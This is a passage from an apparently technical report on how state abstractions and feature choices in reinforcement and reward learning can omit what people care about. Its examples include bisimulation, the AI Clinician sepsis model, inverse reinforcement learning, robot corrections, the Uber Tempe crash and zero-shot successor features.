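Researchers have since found weaker conditions, but these also depend on the reward. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, show that grouping can preserve the optimal policy even when states in a group don't have identical rewards and transitions. It is enough that, for every policy, each group's value is a fixed weighted average of the original states' values and the groups' transitions are consistent with these averages. Each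 group's reward is also a weighted average of the original rewards, which the method assumes are known.

### A dishwashing robot and a stained wall

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) explains bisimulation with the standard example of a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen. New wallpaper changes nothing relevant to the task, so a bisimulation can leave it out and describe the kitchen by where the dishes are and how dirty they are.

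The paper's method for finding such a description starts with the variables the reward depends on and adds every variable that influences them, directly or indirectly. In cart-pole, a common test in which a moving cart balances a pole, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. The description also needs the two velocities, because they determine later positions and angles. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting description satisfies the bisimulation requirement in every environment in a family if the reward is the same throughout the family and the causal structure meets certain conditions.

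Suppose a resident dislikes the water stains on the wallpaper. The robot causes them by splashing, but they don't affect the dishes, so the recipe left them out. The resident watches two washes that get the dishes equally clean and prefers the one that kept the wall dry. If the dishes were in the same places throughout, both washes have the same description, and the preference can't change the reward. If the robot held the plates nearer the wall when it splashed, the learner may penalise that position instead, just as the coffee robot could learn to avoid the laptop's usual spot.

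Zhang and colleagues' method would solve the problem if someone ran it again with stains included in the reward, but that person would first have to know that the stains matter. The new description would include the stains and their causes, such as the water pressure and the angle of the tap.

If the resident decides that dirty pans matter more than dirty cups, the description doesn't need to change, because the new reward depends on the same variables. Coarser groupings stay valid under fewer changes to the reward. In the coffee example, raising the reward for the letter from 1 to 3 makes going worth 12 in the hallway but still 10 at the desks. The grouping by equal optimal action values is then no longer valid, but the bisimulation grouping still is. The coarser groups save more computation partly because they rely on the exact reward.

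One could also choose variables by looking at many earlier tasks. Walsh and colleagues keep any feature that mattered in at least one of them, so the robot can account for concerns that have come up before. They note that the selected features may not be enough if there were few earlier tasks or if the new one is unusual. A kitchen where stains matter could easily be such a case.

### How deep methods depend on the reward

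When the input is a camera image, nobody can list the groups, so researchers train an encoder to produce similar embeddings for states that behave similarly. Deep bisimulation methods define a distance between two pictures x₁ and x₂:

d(x₁, x₂) = c₁ × (difference in reward) + c₂ × (difference in what happens next).

The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the two parts. The second part compares the probabilities of the possible next pictures, using d itself to measure how far apart those pictures are. Training adjusts the encoder until distances between embeddings match d. If two kitchens differ only in a stain that affects neither the reward nor later events, the distance between them is 0, and training pulls their embeddings together.

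Another approach combines reward prediction with self-prediction. One small network predicts the reward from the current embedding and action, and another predicts the next embedding. The encoder and both networks are trained together to reduce the errors in these predictions. Telling a stained wall from a clean one doesn't reduce those errors, so the encoder needn't keep the two apart, though the training doesn't actively pull them together. Self-prediction alone isn't enough because, as *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, an encoder that outputs zero for every picture makes its own next output perfectly predictable. Adding reward prediction rules this out when rewards vary, but such methods can perform poorly when rewards are rare. The paper's own training method can be used without rewards.

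Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five methods that learn such distances with two that don't, on simulated control problems such as making a walker run. They tested 370 combinations of task and visual or numerical distraction. The two methods that don't learn distances were SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction. DBC, the widely used deep bisimulation method, consistently did worst. Two other distance-learning methods did best, SimSR in most tasks with numerical input and RAP in most tasks with images, but SAC and DeepMDP were strong throughout.

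Much of the difference came from details of the networks. On one hard task, turning an object with a simulated finger, adding layer normalisation (a standard rescaling of the numbers inside a network) raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. SimSR scored 885 without it and 917 with it, while DBC stayed below 100 either way.

Luo and colleagues also measured directly how well the encoders ignored distractions. Their denoising factor compares the average distance between embeddings of two states that differ only in the distraction (P) with that between randomly chosen states (N):

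(N − P)/(N + P).

The measure is 1 if the encoder removes the distraction completely. In a separate test, encoders trained only to match the bisimulation-style distances removed some of the noise, but less than encoders trained by self-prediction alone, so the learned distances added little.

A high denoising factor is desirable only if the benchmark defines noise correctly. In this study, noise is anything that changes independently of the agent's actions and has no effect on the reward. Moving backgrounds are an example. Because the robot makes the water stains, they don't count as noise, so a good score on these benchmarks isn't evidence about side effects. A bisimulation would still leave out the stains as long as they don't affect the reward.

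More recent work adjusts the level of detail during learning. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves that the error in an agent's estimated values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the original one. Rosas's method starts with a coarse description and refines it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error, because more practice at the old level of detail would then bring little benefit.

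In three standard tasks (moving between four rooms, driving a taxi, and fetching a key to open a door), the adaptive method reached optimal performance with the equivalent of 32%, 16% and 13% of the original state–action pairs. Exact bisimulation merged no states in any of them. Rosas explains that bisimulation preserves all information about value, while the adaptive method allows errors that may not affect the best policy. All the experiments used problems small enough to store in a table, with known rewards and transitions.

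The measure of abstraction error also includes the difference in reward between the merged states. The owner's rewards for a trip over a bare desk and a trip over a laptop differ by 11, but the learned reward is the same for both. Using the learned reward, the method could therefore report no abstraction error from this merge and so leave the group unsplit.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system for treating sepsis, shows how hard it can be to separate a bad grouping from other faults. Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by the body's response to an infection. In its most severe form, septic shock, more than 40% of patients die in hospital. Doctors try to raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, they still disagree about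 the right balance between the two. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend doses of both, and Komorowski and colleagues published it in 2018.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the system, which was trained on data from 17,083 adults with sepsis in a public database of intensive care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks. For each block, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 groups and suggests the same doses of fluid and noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor, for every patient in that group.

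*Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports, in its review of earlier work, that the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Survival was highest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones, and it fell as the difference grew.

None of the guarantees above covers the 750 groups. Clustering groups patients by how similar their records look, without checking whether their optimal action values are equal. Patients with similar records may well have similar values, but this is a medical hypothesis that the researchers would have to test. To apply the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)², they would need to know how each patient would have done on doses the patient never received.

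The survival pattern isn't strong evidence that the recommendations were better, because doctors chose the doses after seeing the patients. The sickest patients may get unusual doses and also be more likely to die, so deaths could be more common where doses were far from the recommendation even if the dose had no effect. Finer groups wouldn't necessarily remove this fault in the data. Raghu and colleagues trained a related model with a neural network that takes vital signs, laboratory values and other measurements as input. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that estimated mortality for this model was also lowest where doctors' doses matched its recommendations.

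Grouping can make this problem worse. Imagine 100 patients, 80 mildly ill and 20 severely ill. Doctors can tell them apart at the bedside, but the system can't. Mildly ill patients have a 95% chance of surviving on any dose of vasopressor. Severely ill patients have a 60% chance on a high dose and a 40% chance on a low one. Doctors give the high dose to 16 of the severely ill patients and 8 of the mildly ill ones.

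| | Survival on high dose | Survival on low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 95% | 95% |
| Severely ill | 60% | 40% |
| Whole group | 72% | 92% |

For the group as a whole, the low dose looks much better, although it helps nobody and harms the severely ill. Analysing the two groups separately would show the correct effect. The merged group would also show it if doctors had assigned doses by lottery, because about 88% would then survive on the high dose and 84% on the low one. The error therefore occurs only when the groups are merged and the doses reflect the doctors' choices. The numbers are invented, and the real system's advice was towards more vasopressor rather than less, but the same mechanism can produce errors in either direction.

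Other faults come from the reward. Raghu and colleagues' model gets its reward at the end of the patient's record, and the reward is positive if the patient survived. The reward is the same whether the patient recovers fully or survives with permanent kidney damage. More detailed patient groups wouldn't change this. The reward itself would have to include kidney function, and the description of the patient would have to record it.

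Adding goals to the reward raises the problem of how to weight them. *ABC'S of AI* examines OVISS, another reinforcement learning study in critical care, whose reward subtracts 20 for a death and adds 1 each time the noradrenaline dose falls. The article calls these numbers intuitive but points out that they were not calibrated empirically and that many small rewards can add up. Discounting aside, 21 dose reductions would outweigh one death. Here the description includes both death and the drug dose, so better weights could fix the problem without changing the grouping.

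Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Their reward combines the main factors behind mortality with indicators from treatment guidelines. Researchers still have to choose what goes into a reward inferred this way. Yu and Huang also propose a new way to estimate a learned policy's performance from existing records, but they think evaluation is still a severe problem for the whole field because doctors understand too little about sepsis.

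## What happens when engineers list the features by hand?

In feature matching, the standard textbook method of inverse reinforcement learning, an engineer alone chooses the state abstraction by writing a list of features, and the algorithm finds weights for them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the method for tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate more easily than they can describe as a reward. They wrote that they could both drive, but neither felt able to write down a reward for driving well. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the method in much the same form.

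### Feature matching step by step

The engineer supplies a list of features φ(s), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ(s). A policy's return is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) again stands for its feature counts. A policy with the same counts as the expert therefore earns the same return, whatever the weights are. For approximate matches,

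|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖.

If the weights have length at most 1, matching the counts to within ε brings the return to within ε of the expert's. The algorithm looks for such a match as follows:

1. Average the feature counts over the expert's demonstrations. Pick any policy to start with and compute its counts too.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
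3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, the engineer inspects the policies and picks one, or mixes several so that their average counts match the expert's. The final weights may differ from the expert's because many sets of weights can fit the same behaviour.

None of these steps can add a feature. Abbeel and Ng consider the case where the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the listed features. The shortfall in return is then at most proportional to the largest error that the best weights leave at any state. This is reassuring when the errors are small, but if a bare desk is worth +1 and a laptop −10, as before, any single value for both is wrong by at least 5.5 for one of them. The teaching risk measures the same kind of gap.

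The engineer also fixes the scale of each feature. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) identifies this as a hidden assumption of the method. If the engineer shrinks the laptop feature a hundredfold by switching its units, its true weight must grow a hundredfold to compensate. The guarantee can then become a hundred times looser, and the algorithm may stop while the robot still moves over laptops much more often than the expert does.

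Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated highway, using 15 features. Five recorded which lane the car was in, counting the ground on either side of the road as lanes, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated all five. For a careful driver who preferred the right lane, it gave collisions a weight of −0.077 and the right lane a weight of +0.032. For a driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible, it gave collisions a weight of +0.234.

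The same paper opens with a longer list of things drivers care about, including staying far from pedestrians and not changing lanes too often. The 15 features include neither. A driver who weaves between lanes can have the same feature counts as one who changes lanes twice, if they spend the same time in each lane at the same distances from other cars.

### Twenty-two numbers for a taxi route

Many policies can match the same feature counts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gave a principled way to choose among them. The method assigns probabilities to paths so that the feature counts match and no path is otherwise favoured over another. When actions have predictable results, a path's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so paths with equal rewards are equally likely and one more unit of reward makes a path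 about 2.7 times as likely. Training raises a feature's weight when the drivers' paths contain more of it than the model's paths do, and lowers the weight when they contain less, until the averages agree.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other costs. But their 22 features counted only the miles of a route that fell into each class of road type, speed and number of lanes, and how often the driver went straight or made each kind of turn. Safety and stress can affect the learned reward only as far as they correlate with these counts. For example, the features don't distinguish a well-lit street from a dangerous one of the same class.

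On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of the trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. A short list of features can be useful even when it is clearly incomplete. The remaining mismatches could come from missing features, drivers' mistakes or noisy location data, and the scores don't separate these causes.

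### What the robot learns from a push

A robot that learns from corrections uses similar arithmetic while it works. In the simplest version, each feature has a penalty weight, and the robot updates it after a push by the rule

new weight = old weight − α × (feature on the pushed path − feature on the planned path),

where α sets the size of the step. If the push reduced a feature, the robot concludes that the person dislikes that feature and penalises it more.

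Suppose the mug robot has two features, path length and average height above the desk. The straight route over the laptop is 0.8 m long and 0.3 m high. The owner pushes the arm onto a detour around the laptop, which is 1.1 m long but only 0.2 m high because of the way the arm reaches. With α = 1, each push lowers the length weight by 0.3 and raises the height weight by 0.1.

| | Length weight | Height weight | Penalty, straight route | Penalty, detour |
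|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| After one push | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After two | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| After three | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

After three pushes, the robot goes around the laptop because it has learned to prefer low routes and almost ignore their length, though its owner may think it has understood the pushes. It will take the same detour when the desk is empty, and if somebody moves the laptop onto the detour, the robot will carry the mug over it 10 centimetres lower than before.

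Bobu and colleagues produced the same kind of error on a real robot arm. A person kept turning the cup upright, but the robot's only feature was the distance to the table. The robot changed the weight on that distance after each correction, and its path began to oscillate.

### Discounting input that no available reward explains

In their 2020 study of misspecified features, Bobu and colleagues propose estimating how well any available reward explains what the person did. The usual model makes a trip's probability proportional to e^(−β × penalty), where β describes how closely people follow the modelled penalty. At β = 0 they act at random, and at very high β they act almost perfectly. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. If every set of weights fits best with a β near zero, the person looks random under all of them, which suggests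 that the list lacks the feature the person has in mind.

For demonstrations, the robot compares 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β. That is too slow during a task, so for pushes the researchers use a shortcut. They compute the gentlest push that would have changed a feature by the same amount, and estimate

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest one, k is the number of dimensions of a push and λ says how much people mind the effort. If the owner wanted the mug lower, a light push straight down would have done it. The sideways push wasted effort by that standard, so β is low and height is a poor explanation.

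The robot then multiplies its update by the estimated probability that the feature explains the push. If this probability is 10%, the height weight in the example rises from 1.0 to 1.01 instead of 1.1. Pushing an arm sideways is a fairly direct way to lengthen its path, so length is harder to rule out, and the robot might still wrongly learn to tolerate long routes.

Twelve people used a seven-jointed robot arm to demonstrate how to carry a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had the same three features as in the researchers' computed demonstration (efficiency, table and laptop). When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot identified the right feature with high confidence for 10 of the 12. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature covered, the robot's confidence was again low.

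When the starting position changed, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people had taken a short path close to the laptop.

The main test was a study of corrections with 12 new participants, who each used both the standard method and the one that estimates β. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the path they should teach, and measured regret as the difference between that path's features and those of the robot's final path. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced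 regret (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, estimating β made no measurable difference (p = 0.999).

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.005), but their answers about whether the robot completed the task as they wanted or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. One would expect this from a method that keeps the robot from learning unintended things but doesn't help it learn what the person meant to teach.

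A low β may also come from a clumsy person, or from one whose choices don't follow the assumed formula, rather than from a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation to be that a wrong reward can fit the person's input well, which becomes more likely as the set of rewards the robot can represent grows. Omissions are therefore easier to detect with a short list of features than with a flexible neural network, which needs much more varied data to rule out every wrong reward.

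### Teaching the missing feature

A robot with low confidence can ignore the input, learn from it only a little, or stop and ask for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) develops the last option. The robot asks for feature traces, short paths along which the missing feature's value steadily falls. To teach closeness to a laptop, the owner places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

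A small neural network learns the feature from the order of the states. It maps the raw state to a number between 0 and 1 and is trained to give earlier states on a trace higher values than later ones. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, applied to feature values instead of rewards, and it tolerates small wobbles of the owner's hand. Training also treats the start states of all traces as equal in value, and does the same for the end states, which puts the traces on a common scale. Every pair of states on a trace is a training example. A trace of 39 states, the average in the study, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces yield more than 7,000 examples.

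The new feature joins the list with a weight of zero, and the robot then updates its weights using the push that its earlier features couldn't explain. In the mug example, suppose the push lowered the laptop feature's total from 0.8 to 0. The implementation updates only the feature that changed most, so the laptop gets a penalty weight of 0.8 and the other two weights stay at 1.0. The straight route now has a total penalty of 1.10 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.74, and the detour has 1.30. A single push is enough to make the robot take the detour, and it still takes the straight route when the desk is empty.

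Bobu and colleagues compared this with end-to-end learning, where a network learns both the reward and the missing feature from whole demonstrations. In each of three tasks on a real arm, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The missing feature was distance to a laptop in one task, to the table in another, and to a person in the other. The end-to-end network also received the two known features. The researchers chose informative demonstrations for it, which averaged 61 states, compared with 39 for the traces.

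Learning from traces gave a reward closer to the true one than the end-to-end network did at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Its errors shrank with more data, while the network's showed no such trend. The reward learned from traces also produced better paths when tested on 100 random pairs of start and goal. The researchers acknowledge that much more data might close the gap, but the owner would have to provide it.

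An expert had supplied those traces, so the team also asked 12 other people to teach the same three features, with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they worked in a simulator, dragging the arm with a cursor. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference from the expert's wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with 12 people this is weak evidence of no difference. Rewards built on these features beat the end-to-end network, even though that network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

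All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. An owner at home would first have to work out what was wrong with the robot's behaviour. Some concerns, such as comfort, may be too abstract to trace with a robot's hand, and rules that switch on suddenly are awkward to teach as a gradual decline. Owners must also teach features one at a time, and in the version that *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* describes for learning from demonstrations, they teach every feature before demonstrating the whole task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the traces as purely supplementary, because the robot needs other feedback to learn whether people like the feature and how much.

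Engineers still decide what the new feature can depend on. The raw state in these experiments consisted of the positions of joints and objects and the rotation of the robot's hand. If the owner minds the laptop only when the mug is full, the robot can't learn this from any trace, because the state doesn't include how full the mug is. The researchers also found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and rotations together, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. They trained each feature on only one of the two, so somebody had to know which one mattered.

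### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The case involves a driving system's hand-built representation, not a learned reward, but it is relevant because a planner, like a reward, can respond only to differences that its description of the world contains.

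The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's behaviour in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its category. It usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It gave pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that a pedestrian would cross only from the person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

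Whenever an object's category changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. The NTSB's data show how often this happened:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and standing still |
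| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her category, the system gave a person who had been walking steadily across the road the same description as an object that had just appeared there. The description left out her earlier movement, which was the best evidence of where she was going. In the NTSB's words, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

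A better representation might have prevented the crash, but several other failures contributed, and fixing those might have prevented it too. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber, worried about false alarms, had designed it to wait a full second before braking. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of them. The NTSB named the probable cause as the failure of the human operator, who had been looking at her phone, to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

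In the thesis *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu (2023) cites the crash as a case of misaligned representations, on the grounds that the car had no concept of a jaywalking pedestrian. The NTSB reports more specifically that the system had a category for pedestrians and some means of predicting that they would cross between crosswalks. The system failed because that prediction depended on a stable classification.

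### The case for lists that people can read

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its category changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB it estimated that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Because engineers had written the categories and rules in terms that people understand, investigators could point to a particular rule, explain what it had done and check whether the company had replaced it.

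Learned weights on a hand-made list are almost as easy to check. Anyone who sees a weight of +0.234 on collisions in Abbeel and Ng's table can tell, without watching the car drive, that something is wrong with the reward or with the driver who taught it. Learning from a short list also takes less data. In a test on a large grid, the same algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers specified in advance which features mattered. Bobu and Peng accept this advantage, and say that learning directly from raw states needs so much data that it struggles to generalise. But they object that nobody can list every feature people might care about.

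Reading a list of features is also more likely to reveal a bad entry than a missing one. A reader can see a weight with the wrong sign, but will notice that jaywalkers are missing only by thinking of them. Experience doesn't reliably reveal omissions either. Uber's test vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the night of the crash.

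## What is lost when the representation is learned before the reward?

A hand-written feature list omits whatever its author didn't think of, so many researchers let a neural network learn the features from data instead. They train an encoder on reward-free recordings of a robot or a simulated agent. Then they freeze it and fit a reward to its output, as Krack and colleagues did with their image encoder. These recordings are easy to collect, and one encoder can serve many later tasks.

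An encoder can't keep everything, and at this stage nobody has told it what matters. What it keeps depends on its training objective. For the coffee robot, four common objectives could have these effects:

| What the encoder is trained to do | What it can lose |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the state from the embedding | Details that add little to the total error, such as a small object in a large scene |
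| Work out which action led from one state to the next | Things the robot's actions don't affect, such as what is lying on the desk |
| Predict the next embedding | Almost anything, because similar embeddings are easy to predict |
| Give successive states similar embeddings while keeping the features different from one another | Brief events, such as a splash |

### Successor features

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is the case where the loss can be calculated exactly. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) defines a zero-shot agent as one that first studies its environment without rewards. When someone later specifies a reward, the agent immediately produces a good policy, with no further learning or planning.

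One way to build such an agent uses successor features, the discounted totals of each feature that a policy will collect from now on:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow when the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to the policy. They are feature counts that start from a particular state and action, so a reward of w · φ gives the policy a return of w · ψ.

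Suppose the features are laptop crossings and metres travelled. Ignoring the discount, the straight route has successor features (1, 0.8) and the detour has (0, 1.1). With weights of (−1, −1), the straight route is worth −1.8 and the detour −1.1, so the robot takes the detour. If the owner removes the laptop penalty, the weights become (0, −1) and the values become −0.8 and −1.1, so the robot switches to the straight route without new training.

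Before it knows the real reward, the agent practises on many weight vectors z and learns a policy for each reward z · φ. When somebody reveals a reward r, the agent finds the closest weighted sum of its features by least squares:

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹E[φr].

The averages are over the states in the training data, and φφᵀ is the table of products of every pair of features. The agent then follows the policy it learned for this z. If training succeeded, that policy is guaranteed to be optimal when the reward is in the span of the features, meaning it is a weighted sum of them. There is no guarantee for other rewards.

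Take three equally common states: the mug is over a bare desk, over a laptop, or on a shelf. The encoder has learned one feature, "over a desk", with values (1, 1, 0). The owner's reward is (1, −1, 0). Then E[φ²] = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3 and E[φr] = (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0, so z = 0. The fitted reward is zero in all three states, so the agent is indifferent between having the mug over the bare desk and having it over the laptop, which the owner wanted to avoid.

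The problem arises because a zero-shot agent has to fix its features before it knows the reward. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that suitable features exist for any single reward, since the reward itself can be the feature.

### Losing a reward without merging any states

Requiring the reward to lie in the span of the features is stricter than requiring the encoder to keep states distinct. For example, say three desks are at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the encoder's only feature is position, so each desk has a different description. The owner wants coffee at the middle desk, so the reward is (0, 1, 0). Least squares gives z = 1/5 and fitted rewards of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so the robot goes to the desk at position 2.

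A small neural network that takes the same feature as input could fit this reward perfectly, but the zero-shot agent can't use one because it has learned to predict only totals of the feature. Two steps at the middle desk and one step at each end both give a total position of 2, but the true reward is 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

A few features are sometimes enough to produce the right policy, even for a reward outside their span. Touati and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves left or right around a ring. The sine and cosine of its angle are enough to reach any position on the ring, however many there are. On a ring of 12 positions, like a clock, the fitted reward for reaching 3 o'clock is highest there and falls steadily to its lowest value at 9 o'clock. It leads to the right policy even though the true reward is 1 at 3 o'clock and 0 elsewhere. But if the owner accepts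 either 12 o'clock or 6 o'clock, the two positions' features cancel out, z is zero, and the agent has no reason to go anywhere.

### Forward–backward representations

With successor features, somebody has to choose an objective for learning φ. Forward–backward representations avoid this by learning the features and the policies together. One network, F, describes where the agent is heading, and another, B, describes states as destinations. Training adjusts them until

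F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

predicts how often the agent will visit s′ if it starts with action a in state s and follows policy z, with later visits discounted and the result divided by how common s′ is in the data. When a reward arrives, the agent computes z = E[r(s)B(s)], and F(s, a, z) · z is then the value of each action.

If the prediction were exact, the policy would be optimal for any reward. But *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) shows that an exact prediction needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, and a continuous space has infinitely many. Touati and colleagues explain that with fewer dimensions, the guarantee again covers only rewards in the span of B.

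*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes B as a projection of the reward onto a shorter list of numbers, z. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a reward can be any list of 4,000 numbers. If z has 50 numbers, there are at least 3,950 independent ways to change the reward that leave z, and therefore the agent's behaviour, unchanged. These changes form the kernel of B, just as the changes a learner couldn't detect formed the kernel of A in the calculation of teaching risk.

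Engineers can also restrict the method deliberately. In earlier work that Touati and colleagues describe, F received camera images but B received only the agent's position. The agent could then handle any reward that depended only on position, even a complicated one, but not a reward that depended on anything else in the picture.

### Eleven methods on thirteen tasks

Touati and colleagues compared forward–backward representations with successor features built on ten kinds of φ. The tasks came from four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. The methods learned from reward-free recordings that three exploration programs had collected. The researchers then specified each task by giving the rewards of 10,000 states or, in the maze, the goal. They compared the scores with those of TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained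 separately for each task on the same recordings with rewards added.

Forward–backward representations reached 81% of TD3's performance on average, and 85% on the data recorded by one of the exploration programs. The best of the ten kinds of φ, which gives successive states similar embeddings, reached 74%. Most of the others did well in some environments and failed in others. Even random features from an untrained network worked well for the four-legged robot.

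The maze shows how a sensible encoder can fail. On one set of recordings, five kinds of φ scored between 4 and 9 points, while the other methods scored between 532 and 759. The five were the random features, the encoder trained to rebuild the state, and three trained to predict actions or next states. The state in the maze is only the agent's two coordinates, so an encoder can meet those training objectives perfectly by passing the coordinates on. But no weighted sum of two coordinates peaks at a goal in the middle of the maze.

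Looking at the embeddings wouldn't have revealed the fault. When the researchers plotted them in two dimensions, the encoder trained to reconstruct the state produced a recognisable map of the maze but performed badly, while the best kind of φ worked well even though its embeddings had no visible pattern.

These were small simulations in which actions always had predictable results, and most of the tasks, such as walking, running and jumping, depended on how the body moves. A score of 85% on them is weak evidence about rewards for something incidental to movement, such as keeping a wall dry. The missing 15% is also not all due to the span. Di Ventura and colleagues divide the error of zero-shot methods into errors from inferring the task, representing the reward and approximating the values.

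### Zero-shot methods since 2025

Recent methods learn better features and choose better among their policies, but most keep the weighted sum. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from November, still turns a reward into z by linear regression. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) confirms that rewards outside the span lead to noticeable fitting errors and worse performance. ("Behavioral foundation model" is a newer name for an agent of this kind.)

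Some research looks for the features that work best when the later tasks are unknown. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the best features for three families of random tasks: reaching a random goal, dense random rewards, and rewards scattered over a few states. The best features are the same for all three, assuming that the agent stays close to the behaviour in its recordings. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) trains the features to maximise expected performance over an assumed distribution of rewards, and recommends a mixture of distributions with as few built-in assumptions as possible. That is reasonable when nothing is known about the tasks. But people's concerns aren't random, and an engineer who knows that laptops matter could use a distribution that gives more weight to rewards involving laptops.

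Another approach adds a penalty that keeps the features diverse. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, find that training an encoder only to predict its own next embedding makes the features of different states more similar, which shrinks the span. With the penalty, this simple method matches or beats more complex ones. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the features are relevant, though. Touati and colleagues had pointed out that an encoder in the maze could satisfy such a penalty by keeping the two coordinates and amplifying some irrelevant features.

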